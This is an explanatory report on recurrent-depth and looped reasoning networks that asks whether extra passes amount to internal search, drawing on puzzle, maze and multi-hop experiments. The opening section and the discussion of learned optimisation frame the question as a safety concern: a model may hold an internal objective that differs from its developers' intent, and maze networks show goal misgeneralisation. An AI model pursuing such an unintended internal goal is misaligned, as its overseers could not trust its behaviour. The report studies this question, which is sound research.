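# Recurrent-depth and recursive reasoning models, and whether their extra iterations amount to internal search

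## Looped computation and the question of internal search

A looped model, or recurrent-depth model, is a neural network that applies the same block of layers many times to one input before it answers. Researchers have built looped models for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes (the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model) and for language (Huginn and Ouro), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth too. Such models often do better when the block runs more times, and researchers disagree about why. The extra runs may just let the network finish a long calculation. They may also amount to search, in which the network internally generates possible answers, tests them against some standard and rejects those that fail. The difference matters for safety because a network that searches has an internal standard for a good answer, and that standard could differ from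 the one its developers intended.

### How a loop computes

A neural network turns an input into an output using a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using other numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, keep one list, called a vector, for each position in the input, such as a word fragment or a cell of a Sudoku grid. Each transformer layer first uses attention to move information between positions, then transforms each position's vector separately. An ordinary 28-layer transformer has 28 sets of weights and uses each set once.

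A looped model uses some of its sets again and again, which is what "shared weights" means. The vectors that go from one run of the block to the next make up the latent state. Two equations describe the process:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

y(t) = g(h(t))

Here x is the input, h(t) is the latent state after t passes, f is the repeated block, and g represents the layers that turn a state into an answer. Each pass applies the same f to update h, and y(t) is the readout after pass t. Since g accepts the state after any pass, y(t) is the answer the model would have given had it stopped there. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this "an exact readout" for Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of passes. In an ordinary transformer, applying the output layers to a middle layer's state gives only an approximation, because they were not trained to decode it.

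*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced looping to transformers. The Universal Transformer loops over depth, repeatedly revising the vectors at all positions at once with the same weights, whereas older recurrent networks loop over positions, reading a sentence word by word. A halting mechanism let each position stop after its own number of steps. On a set of questions about short stories, the average number of steps was 2.3 when the answer needed one supporting fact, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 when it needed three. The spread around those averages was wide, but the trend was an early sign that the number of steps might increase with the length of a deduction.

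Effective depth is the number of layers the data goes through in sequence, counting repeats. Huginn has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after, so r passes give 2 + 4r + 2 layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that 32 passes make 132 layers from eight stored ones. Different arrangements can give the same depth. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) get 112 layers from 28 stored ones either by running the whole stack four times (28 × 4) or by running a middle block of 12 eight times between two outer groups of eight (8 + 12 × 8 + 8).

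### Where the input enters and where the state settles

In the first equation, x appears inside f, so the block receives the input again at every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls this a re-read loop, and Huginn is an example. In a carry loop such as Ouro, the input only sets the starting state, and each later state is computed from the previous one as h(t+1) = f(h(t)). The state must therefore hold both the input and the results of earlier passes.

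Geiping and colleagues justify re-reading by comparing it with gradient descent, which lowers an error in many small steps and needs the data at each one. In a toy example, a loop updates its state h by the rule f(h, x) = h/2 + x, where the input x is 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and on towards 6, and it approaches 6 from any other start too. Without x in the rule, the state would halve towards 0 whatever the question was. Real carry loops need not lose the input in this way, but one that pulled every state to a single point would. When Huang and colleagues added re-reading to otherwise matched models, scores rose on tasks that depend on details of the prompt but fell on a test of competition mathematics.

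The value 6 in the toy case is a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged:

h* = f(h*, x)

A block with several layers can reach a fixed point while the vectors still change from layer to layer within it. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in several looped language models each layer settles at its own fixed point, so every pass through the block repeats the same cycle of states. The fixed-point equation does not guarantee that h* gives the right answer. A fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer is called spurious, and a loop that reaches one exactly will produce the same wrong answer on every later pass.

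### Training through the loop

Networks learn by backpropagation, in which the training program measures the error of an answer, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change to reduce it. A looped model uses the same weights in every pass, so the program adds up each weight's effects across passes. Going back through every pass requires keeping all the intermediate states in memory. Geiping and colleagues therefore went back through only the last eight passes, which keeps memory use constant however long the loop runs. Training for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model goes back through only the latest step.

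Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Looped Transformers*, that which readouts to score is a separate choice. Huginn's training scores only the final readout, which lets earlier states hold partial results. Deep supervision scores readouts at many steps of the loop. This pushes the model to reach a right answer as early as possible, and it may encourage complete guesses where a partial result would have been more useful.

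What counts as extrapolation also depends on training, since it means using more passes, or solving larger problems, than the model did in training. Le and colleagues warn that a gain at a greater depth is not evidence of extrapolation if training already covered that depth. Huginn was trained with a random number of passes, averaging about 32 and occasionally far higher, so an improvement between 32 and 48 passes is still within its training range. The two kinds of extrapolation do not always occur together. The survey describes a model trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 reasoning steps; extra passes let it solve some longer chains.

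### Between writing steps down and solving from scratch

Most current reasoning models do extra computation through a chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps as text and reading them back. A looped model does it internally, before any word appears. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare the two by representing a calculation as a graph with one node per operation. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, since four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. A chain of thought works through the graph node by node, so the number of steps it needs grows with the graph's size (seven here). A loop can complete a whole round in each iteration, so it needs only as many iterations as the graph's depth (three), provided that the network is wide enough to hold all the partial sums at once.

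Chains of thought have some advantages over loops. A language model usually picks each written word at random from a range of likely ones, so repeated chains differ. Xu and Sato prove that this randomness makes it feasible to do some approximate counting and sampling that a deterministic loop cannot do. A chain of thought also leaves text that people can inspect, whereas a loop leaves vectors, though the text is not always a faithful account of the computation.

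The comparison with amortised optimisation, also called amortised inference, bears more directly on search. Many problems require finding the y that minimises an objective function for a given x. A conventional solver starts afresh on each problem, but a network can be trained once to map x to the solution for a whole family of problems. In an example from *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems that needed 8 seconds to solve from scratch. The tutorial distinguishes fully amortised models, which do not use the objective function when they run, from semi-amortised ones, which do, usually over several iterations and sometimes in a latent space.

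Looped networks resemble semi-amortised methods in improving a state over many passes, but they do not receive the cost function. A Sudoku model, for example, receives the given digits but not a count of the rules its current grid breaks. By the strict definition it is fully amortised, however long it runs, unless training has built some measure of error into the looped block. Much of the dispute about search is over whether training has done so.

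### What counts as search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well by some objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". For a single puzzle, search means generating candidate answers and using some internal criterion to judge which to keep or discard.

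Under this definition, a system's behaviour alone cannot show whether it searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the searching. A network that solves Sudoku might be similar, in that gradient descent searched through possible weights during training and the finished network only applies the result.

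Conventional puzzle programs search explicitly. In backtracking, as *G-RRM* (2026) describes it, the program puts a permissible digit in an empty cell, then moves to another. When some cell has no permissible digit left, the program undoes its latest choice and tries a different one. If a solution exists, this procedure will find it. Practical solvers postpone guessing as long as they can. The solver in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) first applies two deductive rules and guesses only when neither yields anything, starting with the cell that has the fewest candidates.

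A process can reach a good result without comparing alternatives. *Selection vs Control* contrasts selection among explicitly given possibilities with control, as in the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, which corrects a single course in flight. A loop that gradually makes a single draft more consistent is closer to control.

Some researchers doubt that anyone could recognise search inside a network. *Searching for Search* argues that candidates may exist only in a compressed form that looks nothing like a finished answer, and *searching for searching for search* calls the project "conceptually fraught". These doubts are weaker for puzzles, where researchers know the rules and what a candidate answer has to specify. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient to raise the wider worry about AI systems with goals of their own, so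 a Sudoku network that backtracks would not be alarming in itself.

### A puzzle with four cells

Take four cells, a, b, c and d, each either true or false, and five rules:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. if a then c
4. if c then d
5. if d then not b

Only one assignment satisfies all five: a, c and d are true and b is false.

Suppose the puzzle states that a is true, and each pass of a loop applies every rule once to the cells known so far. The first pass fills c, the second fills d, and the third sets b to false, so the number of correct cells rises from one to four. If the loop stopped after two passes, b would still be blank and the attempt would count as a failure. Accuracy therefore depends on the number of passes, even though the loop never generates or discards a candidate.

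Now suppose the puzzle gives nothing. Every rule links two unknown cells, so no rule on its own fills any of them, and a solver limited to one rule at a time has to assume something. Let it assume that a is false. Rule 1 then makes b true, and rule 2 makes b false. The solver has met a contradiction, so it withdraws the assumption, sets a to true and finishes in three rounds as before. That is search. (Had it happened to start with a true, it would have completed the grid without taking anything back, so even a searching solver can leave no rejected candidate behind.)

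A slightly better solver can skip all this by combining rules 1 and 2, which together imply that a is true whatever b is. It ends with the same grid, so we can't tell from a correct answer which method produced it. A network may well learn to combine rules this way during training.

A solver can also start with every cell filled in and repair the errors. Setting all four cells to false breaks only rule 1. Flipping a then leaves only rule 3 broken, flipping c next leaves only rule 4 broken, and flipping d satisfies every rule. But a solver that accepts a flip only when it lowers the number of broken rules never leaves the all-false grid, because any single flip from there still leaves at least one rule broken. The grid is a spurious fixed point for that solver. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, explain the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's spurious fixed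 points in much the same way, as states with few conflicts where every nearby state is worse.

### Four readings of a gain

The simplest explanation for a gain from extra passes is added depth, since a calculation with many dependent steps needs many layers and a loop supplies them. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites evidence that on synthetic tasks such as addition, a block of k layers looped L times nearly matches kL separate layers and clearly beats k layers run once. Le and colleagues describe a comparison of language models trained on the same data. A 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for 24 separate layers, though it was worse at predicting ordinary text. A four-layer block run six times scored 4.5 points below the separate layers. Depth can therefore provide much of the benefit without a loop, and a loop can leave a model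 with too few distinct weights.

Refinement means moving one current answer towards consistency. Olszowiec and colleagues reason that if a loop does this, its steps should shrink. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) reports this in a small language model with three looped regions. The steps shrank within five to ten passes, and each pointed in a somewhat different direction from the last. The authors rightly call their evidence observational, since the steps would also shrink once a search had finished.

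Ren and Liu argue that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves puzzles by repeated guessing. On a hard puzzle, its error often stays flat for many steps and then drops to zero almost at once, as if each step were another attempt. The model still needs some way to keep the right answer once it reaches it. A stable fixed point can do that without comparing anything, but if the state stays at right answers and moves away from wrong ones, the loop is already partly testing them. This is close to search, but search also requires the model to drop a candidate because of what is wrong with it.

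Search itself has its advocates. Geiping and colleagues hoped that a latent loop would allow "the deep exploration of multiple directions simultaneously", and *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* argues that Huginn does search. The four readings lead to different expectations:

| Reading | Average accuracy | Single problems | More passes or larger problems than in training | Interventions on the latent state |
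|---|---|---|---|---|
| More depth | Rises until the longest chains are complete | Cells fill in order of dependence | Longer chains succeed, given more passes | Changing an intermediate result changes whatever follows from it |
| Refinement | Rises by smaller and smaller amounts | Error falls gradually and steps shrink | Little changes once the state has settled | A small push dies out and the same answer returns |
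| Repeated guessing | Rises as long as the guesses vary | A long plateau, then a jump at an unpredictable pass | Further attempts help, and so do restarts | A new starting state changes which problems succeed |
| Search | Rises as failed candidates narrow the options | Definite wrong candidates appear, break a rule and vanish | Problems that need more trial and error need more passes | Blocking the signal of a broken rule keeps a bad candidate alive |

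Although papers report the accuracy curve more often than the other tests, it is the weakest of them because guessing and deduction can produce the same curve. If each pass is an independent guess that solves an unsolved puzzle with probability 0.1, the share solved after t passes is 1 − 0.9^t, which is 41% after five passes and 81% after sixteen. The curve is identical if the model instead does one round of deduction per pass, and a tenth of the puzzles need one round, a tenth of the remainder need two, and so on. Ren and Liu likewise found that the average doesn't show how a real model solves individual puzzles, since the average error falls smoothly while individual puzzles are solved suddenly.

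Sorting problems by the work they require is more informative. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) grades each Sudoku by its chain depth, the number of rounds a reference solver needs when it fills in every cell that simple rules force in each round. If extra iterations act as added depth rather than search, the number of passes a network needs should grow with chain depth. The paper's recursive model solved 80% of boards at its first stage and kept improving on hard ones until about the sixteenth. This fits the prediction, but hard boards would also take longer if the model were searching. A cleaner test would hold chain depth constant and vary how many wrong assumptions a solver has to withdraw.

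Failures need the same care, because a wrong readout may only mean that the model has not finished computing. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a Tiny Recursive Model on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of its usual 16, and the share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5%. They distinguish three things that are combined in a single accuracy figure: whether the right answer has appeared, whether the state is still changing, and whether a small disturbance to the state grows or dies out.

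Interventions test the definition of search most directly because they act on the model's internal structure. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a latent state. In the four-cell puzzle, a probe might find "a is false" after the first pass, but that could be a default value rather than a candidate. Ablation deletes part of the state, and patching replaces it with the corresponding part from another run. If a researcher removed the conflict over b and the model then kept "a is false" instead of switching to "a is true", the conflict would be the cause of the rejection. A loop that had combined rules 1 and 2 would not have made that assumption.

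## Small recurrent networks on tasks with a known algorithm

Tasks with a known algorithm provide the clearest test of these interpretations, because researchers can compare a network's state after each pass with the stage the algorithm would have reached. Researchers first tested only whether a network trained on small problems could solve larger ones when its loop ran for longer, and it often could. They later examined what such networks compute. Where they could identify a procedure, it followed a single deterministic path and never compared alternative answers.

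### Longer strings and larger mazes

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on three tasks. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and each output bit is the parity of the input bits up to that position (1 if the number of ones is odd, 0 if it is even). The string 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. In the maze task, the network receives an image of a maze and has to mark every pixel on the shortest path from start to finish. In the chess task, it has to find the best move in a puzzle position.

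The networks were convolutional, so each layer combined a position only with its close neighbours, and information needed many layers to cross a long string or a large maze. After ten passes, recurrent networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 31% of 40-bit strings, while ordinary networks of the same depth solved 25%. With more passes, the recurrent networks solved more than 90%. Ordinary networks with more layers, up to 528, solved at most 53%. On mazes, recurrent networks trained with 20 passes on 9 × 9 grids solved about half of the 13 × 13 grids, and five extra passes raised that above 70%. The gains on chess were modest.

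For these scores, Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the pass with the most confident readout. This rule compares candidate answers, but the evaluation program applied it from outside the network, so the scores do not show that a network could keep a right answer once it had one.

Some of the readouts looked a lot like search. In one maze, the readout after four passes marked two routes leading away from the same end. By the seventh pass only the correct route was left, and by the ninth a few pixels were wrong again. Two routes would also appear if the network were ruling out corridors by deduction and had not finished eliminating the wrong route. In one chess position, the readout spread its confidence over several rook moves and a queen check before settling on a rook move. On prefix sums, the readouts became correct from left to right, as they would for a simple program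 that runs along the string and keeps a count.

### Overthinking

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that these networks broke down when run for many more passes than in training. On slightly larger problems, accuracy rose with more passes, peaked and then fell sharply, which they called overthinking. They suspected two causes. Each pass received only the state from the previous pass, so small distortions could build up until the state no longer represented the problem. Training with a fixed number of passes also let the networks learn behaviour tied to a particular pass, such as an operation that happens only on the fifth.

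To stop the distortions from building up, they attached the input to the state at every pass, which made the networks re-read loops. To discourage behaviour tied to a particular pass, they trained from intermediate states:

1. The training program picks a random number n and runs the loop for n passes, without recording them for backpropagation.
2. It treats the resulting state as a new starting point and runs k more passes, where k is also random.
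3. It scores the readout and adjusts the weights according to those last k passes alone.

The network therefore learns to improve any partial solution it receives, even a flawed one, at any point in the loop. In training, the sum of n and k never exceeded 30. The table shows the best accuracy each version reached at any number of passes, after training on 32-bit strings, 9 × 9 mazes and easier chess puzzles.

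| Version | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Training from intermediate states | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Input at every pass | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both changes | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

On strings and mazes, most of the improvement came from supplying the input again. Networks with both changes reached their highest accuracy after about 240 passes on the strings and 980 on the mazes, and further passes did not lower it. With 2,000 passes, they solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201. Of the 26 failures, 20 were wrong by a single pixel. One network solved an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 passes, more than 600 times as many as it had used in training.

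On chess puzzles, by contrast, the peak accuracies of all four versions were within four points of one another. The main benefit of making both changes was that accuracy held steady, while the other versions declined after about 70 passes. On still harder puzzles, accuracy seemed to reach a limit. Extra passes therefore helped least on the task that most obviously calls for search, since conventional chess programs compare many lines of play. This is weak evidence that these loops are better at extending a fixed procedure than at searching. The difficulty ratings come from human players, and Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that they may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

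Bansal and colleagues also ran networks on 13 × 13 mazes for 50 passes and then replaced the state with zeros. The networks with re-supplied input solved the mazes again. When the state was instead replaced with one from a different maze, networks with both changes still reached the right answer every time, whereas those without re-supplied input never did. In the prefix-sum task, the researchers flipped one input bit after the network had finished. The correction took longer when the bit was nearer the start of the string, as expected if the change has to pass through every later output.

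So these loops keep correcting the state against the input rather than playing out a sequence fixed at the start. But this correction does not require comparing alternatives, since a rule that recomputes each cell from its neighbours and the original image would recover in the same way.

### The same answer from any start

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed that path independence explains why some loops benefit from extra passes and others deteriorate. A loop is path independent if it settles into the same state, or the same repeating cycle of states, wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly applying the toy rule h/2 + 3 approaches 6 from any starting value, whereas the result of repeatedly applying h + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of passes.

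Their test runs the network on two problems, A and B, until it settles on each. It then runs the network on A again, starting from B's final state, and on B, starting from A's. If the loop is path independent, each problem will lead to the same final state as before. The score is the cosine similarity between a problem's final states in the two runs, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze and one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. When the researchers then searched for starting states that would make the networks fail, the first network still solved every maze and the second solved none.

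A correlation like this could have some other cause, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in ways meant to change path independence directly. Starting half of the training examples from random noise and varying the number of passes each raised both the path-independence score and the accuracy on longer strings. Penalising agreement between runs from different starts lowered both. Because accuracy rose and fell with the score, the claim that path independence improves accuracy on longer strings is fairly convincing for this task.

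Path independence is evidence against repeated guessing, because guessing would make the answer depend on the starting state. The network could still be searching, since a thorough search for a unique solution would also reach the same answer from any starting state.

### Dead ends

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze networks from Bansal and colleagues and from Anil and colleagues on mazes made harder in two ways other than size. Every training maze had no loops, so only one route led to the finish, and every start was a dead end with a single open neighbour. The new mazes varied these two features.

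Bansal's network matched its reported performance on mazes of the familiar type, solving every test maze up to 99 × 99 with 3,000 passes. But when the start could have several open neighbours, its accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and Anil's network fell to 94%. Both networks did even worse on mazes with loops, where running Bansal's network beyond 30 passes made no difference.

The errors Bansal's network made show that it was roughly following dead-end filling, an algorithm that blocks every open cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and finish, and repeats until there is nothing left to block. This leaves only the route in a maze without loops. If there is a loop, every cell on it has at least two open neighbours, so the algorithm never blocks any of them and the loop stays in the answer. Bansal's network made the same mistake. Across 143,000 mazes, its output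 matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong. They differ because dead-end filling can handle a start with several open neighbours and the network often can't.

Dead-end filling does not compare routes. Each cell it blocks is a forced deduction that no later step reverses, and the order of blocking does not affect the result. The blocking moves inwards from the tip of a dead end, so long dead ends take many rounds to fill and larger mazes need more passes. In a picture like the one from 2021, both routes would remain visible until the filling had moved along the wrong one. A network can therefore use extra passes to go from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99 mazes without searching.

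Knutson and colleagues also found that in most mazes the network's state kept alternating between two points, rather than converging to a fixed point as Bansal and colleagues had described. The readout was still the correct path, but a program that waited for the state to stop changing would never have halted on these mazes. Anil's network reached a fixed point every time, yet it was the less accurate of the two networks on the largest mazes.

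Adding even a few loops to the training mazes greatly improved overall accuracy. However, the retrained networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not identify the algorithm the networks had learned. They suggest that the original failure was goal misgeneralisation, in which a network learns a rule that matches the intended one during training but differs from it on new cases. *DART* (2026) also tries to improve extrapolation through training, without changing the recurrent architecture. It attributes the difficulty to valid outputs being few compared with invalid ones.

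### What added depth allows

Experiments show what training found in particular cases, while theory can establish which problems a network of a given depth could solve with the best possible weights. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), study graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path links two nodes. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, summarise the result as showing that a transformer can solve the problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but that no fixed depth is enough if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold.

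Such a small depth can be enough because each round can double the length of the paths covered. If A reaches B and B reaches C, then A reaches C. Applying that rule repeatedly to all pairs at once extends direct links to paths of up to two steps, then four, then eight, so ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 steps. The network must be able to store all those connections at once. Xu and Sato's comparison with chain of thought relies on the same kind of reduction in sequential steps.

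Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that a looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought in T passes, assuming it has a scratchpad for the intermediate results. They also prove that many iterative algorithms with short descriptions can run on a looped model of nearly the smallest possible depth.

Their experiments compare three models: a block of k layers run once, the same block run L times, and kL separate layers. One task is to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. With 32 numbers, a single layer scored 0%, the same layer run 12 times scored 99.6%, and 12 separate layers scored 100%. Another task is to follow a chain of 32 references back through a string of letters. A single layer scored 49.0%, the same layer run six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%.

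On synthetic arithmetic problems, a single layer scored 24.5% when run once, 52.3% when run twice, 69.9% when run four times and 73.2% when run eight times. Eight separate layers also scored 73.2%, so depth alone accounts for the gains. None of the addition problems was longer than those in training, so these scores don't measure extrapolation to longer problems.

These results don't show what a network will learn in training. Thirty-two separate layers could do whatever a four-layer block does in eight passes, since they could hold eight copies of the same weights. But when Sesodia and colleagues trained both in one setting, the looped block learned the task in all five runs and the separate layers in none. At a lower learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), the separate layers learned it in four runs out of five, so the loop's advantage there was mainly that it made the solution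 easier to learn.

### One hop at a time

The task in that comparison is permutation traversal. The prompt lists the links of a closed cycle of 16 nodes in shuffled order, along with a starting node and a number of hops, and the model has to name the node where the walk ends. The model is rewarded only for correct text and is never told which nodes the walk passes through. The researchers know these nodes, so they can train a probe to detect each one after every layer.

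In the network with a four-layer block and eight passes, the nodes became readable one after another, at about one hop per pass, though the first hop took about two passes and some later passes completed two hops. A network with 16 passes for eight hops also made about one hop per pass in two of the three runs examined, and finished before its last pass. A network with only four passes completed several hops in each. A pass therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of algorithm steps, because training adapts the pace to the number of passes available. When the network with 32 separate layers solved the task, none of the intermediate nodes was readable for the first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable within the next few.

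Patching showed that the looped network uses these nodes. Sesodia and colleagues took the network's state from a second prompt, which had the same cycle but a different start, and copied it in partway through the first prompt. In two of three runs, copying the state after the second pass was enough for the network to finish the second prompt's walk every time. In the third run, the state had to be copied after the sixth pass.

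On a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward lead to the same place as four hops back, so the task allows either route. The network with 16 passes made all 12 forward hops in turn rather than the four backward ones.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested carry loops on a harder version of the task, in which the links are not in the prompt. The model has to memorise facts during training and then combine them, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". An ordinary transformer can fail because it stores a fact in particular layers, and it cannot use the second fact if the data has already passed through the layers that hold it. A loop passes the data through the same layers again, which gives the model another chance to use that fact.

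To test this, Kohli and colleagues presented some facts only individually during training, then asked two-step questions that combined them. A model with a four-layer block run twice learned to answer many of these, but the same block run once never did, and neither did a model with eight separate layers. Patching confirmed that the looped model found the intermediate entity (John Lennon, in the example) and used it for the second step.

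A network trained with six passes on chains of up to 12 hops could handle 14 hops when it ran for more passes, and one trained with eight passes on the same lengths reached 19. Without the extra passes, none of the networks handled chains much longer than those in training. In a separate experiment without the 12-hop limit, networks trained with seven passes learned chains of 16 hops, so they must have completed more than two hops per pass on average.

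In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined two kinds of looped network on a similar task and found a different algorithm in each. Both networks had three layers and were trained on chains of up to 11 hops. Their input was a starting entity followed by a list of relations to apply.

The re-read loop stores the current entity at the position where the answer will appear. On each pass, it attends to the next relation in the list and updates the entity, making exactly one hop. It keeps its place using a component of each relation's vector that marks whether the relation has been used. Liang and colleagues tested this on the 14th relation of a longer chain. Replacing that relation's vector with its used version cut correct hops to 9.4%, and adding the component back restored them to 93.8%.

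The carry loop, which follows Kohli's design, spreads the work along the list, with each entity appearing at the position of the relation that leads to it. The leading edge advances one or two positions per pass. In chains of 14 hops, the researchers replaced the state at the fifth position with one from a chain that started from a different entity. In 73% of cases, the final answer changed to the one that the substituted state leads to.

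None of these circuits compares alternatives. Each applies the next operation to the current result. The tasks hardly require more, since every step has exactly one correct outcome. The findings therefore show that recurrent networks can learn to carry out such steps in order, but provide little evidence about what the networks would do when there are several possible next steps.

### Where the chains break

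Sesodia's networks already struggled when the cycle had 32 nodes. The best of three looped runs learned only the first six hops, and models with 32 separate layers never learned more than the first. Kohli's networks were limited by overthinking. Their margin in favour of the correct entity rose with each pass, peaked and then shrank. This happened at every chain length, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Training with a random number of passes slowed the decline. Supplying the input again at every pass, which had solved the problem for Bansal's maze networks, did not solve it here.

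Liang and colleagues found a possible reason in the carry loop, where an entity's vector goes stale. After several more passes, the model's output layer could still decode the right entity from an early position in 96.9% of cases, but the vector hardly worked as a starting point for the next hop. The model's score for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 with a fresh vector to 0.038 with a stale one. Adding a single direction to the stale vector brought the score back to 0.698. A probe can therefore find information in a state even when the rest of the computation doesn't use it.

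The re-read loop had a different weakness. On inputs of length 30, it made the correct next hop only 5.5% of the time between the 12th and 19th relations. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at its answer position with the one from a matching input of length 20, accuracy rose to 83.6%, so the running result had degraded but the relations were still usable. Further along, the component that marks relations as waiting also faded.

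Neither network recovered reliably from a mistake, so longer chains are more likely to fail. If each hop goes wrong with probability h and no error is repaired, the chance of completing K hops correctly is (1 − h)^K. With an error rate of 2% per hop, that is 68% for 19 hops and 36% for 50. The actual decline is steeper because h grows along the chain.

Bansal's maze networks could recover even after losing their whole state, since each cell of a maze can be recomputed from its neighbours and the image. Errors in a chain are harder to repair, because the network has to return to the last correct entity and repeat the hop from there. The re-read loop has overwritten that entity, and the carry loop still has it but in a stale form. Backtracking search also requires returning to an earlier point and continuing from it, so these circuits would have to change considerably to support it.

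### Right answers without the steps

Success on long chains can also come from a shortcut. In an early version of their experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained a network on chains of up to 40 hops and got strong results at 80. A patching test on a chain of 60 hops showed that only the last few relations mattered much. In that data set, the final relations nearly determined the answer, so the network had learned to use them and skip the rest. They rebuilt the data so that each relation was a permutation, which maps different entities to different entities, so that every hop affects the answer. The figure of 19 hops comes from the rebuilt data.

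Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic. In one of their tasks, each step multiplies the running number by a given multiplier, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. Suppose the modulus is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. A running number s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 whatever s was. A network can ignore everything before those two steps and still be right. A prime modulus rules out this shortcut, because multiplying by anything that is not a multiple of the modulus keeps different running numbers different.

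Both kinds of loop extrapolated to longer sequences much more often when the modulus was composite, as 50 is, than when it was prime. With a modulus of 50, the re-read loop gave correct answers to long problems even though its early running numbers were barely readable. It also succeeded with a modulus of 11, where far more of those numbers were readable.

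## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Every step in the previous section's chains had one correct outcome. But in hard Sudokus, the simple rules often aren't enough, and a solver then has to guess or find a cleverer deduction. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a looped network with only 27 million weights that solves many such puzzles after training on 1,000 examples. The team, mostly at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, credited the results to a two-level design inspired by the brain. Outside researchers roughly reproduced the model's best-known score, but their tests suggested that the hierarchy contributed little and the training procedure contributed a lot.

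### Two states updated at different rates

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) carries two latent states, a low-level state l and a high-level state h. Each has its own transformer block of four layers. If A is the low-level block, B the high-level block and x the puzzle, the updates are:

l ← A(l, h, x)

h ← B(h, l)

In each cycle, A updates l several times while h stays the same, then B uses the latest l to update h once. After a fixed number of cycles, an output layer decodes h into a complete answer, which ends a segment. The next segment starts from the final l and h of the previous one. HRM is a re-read loop because A receives the puzzle at every update, although B receives information about the puzzle only through l.

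*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives the settings used for HRM's published scores. Each segment had two cycles, and each cycle had two low-level updates and one high-level update. Each update used four layers, so a segment's six updates came to 24 layers, and the maximum of 16 segments gave an effective depth of 384 layers.

The two rates are meant to stop the loop from settling too early, after which further passes would do almost nothing. The low-level state can settle while h is constant, but each change to h gives it a new point to settle towards. Wang and colleagues plotted the size of the updates and found that the low-level updates shrank within each cycle and jumped at the start of the next, while the high-level updates shrank steadily. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the plot came from a version with seven cycles of seven updates, far more than in the version that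 produced the scores.

Wang and colleagues write that the high-level module directs the overall strategy and the low-level module carries out "the intensive search or refinement required for each step". This wording doesn't specify whether the low-level module searches or refines.

### The one-step gradient

To save memory, HRM's training backpropagates through only the last update of each block. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut using the mathematics of deep equilibrium models, networks designed to run until their state reaches a fixed point.

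Let f stand for a whole cycle acting on h, and w for the weights. At a fixed point,

h* = f(h*, x, w)

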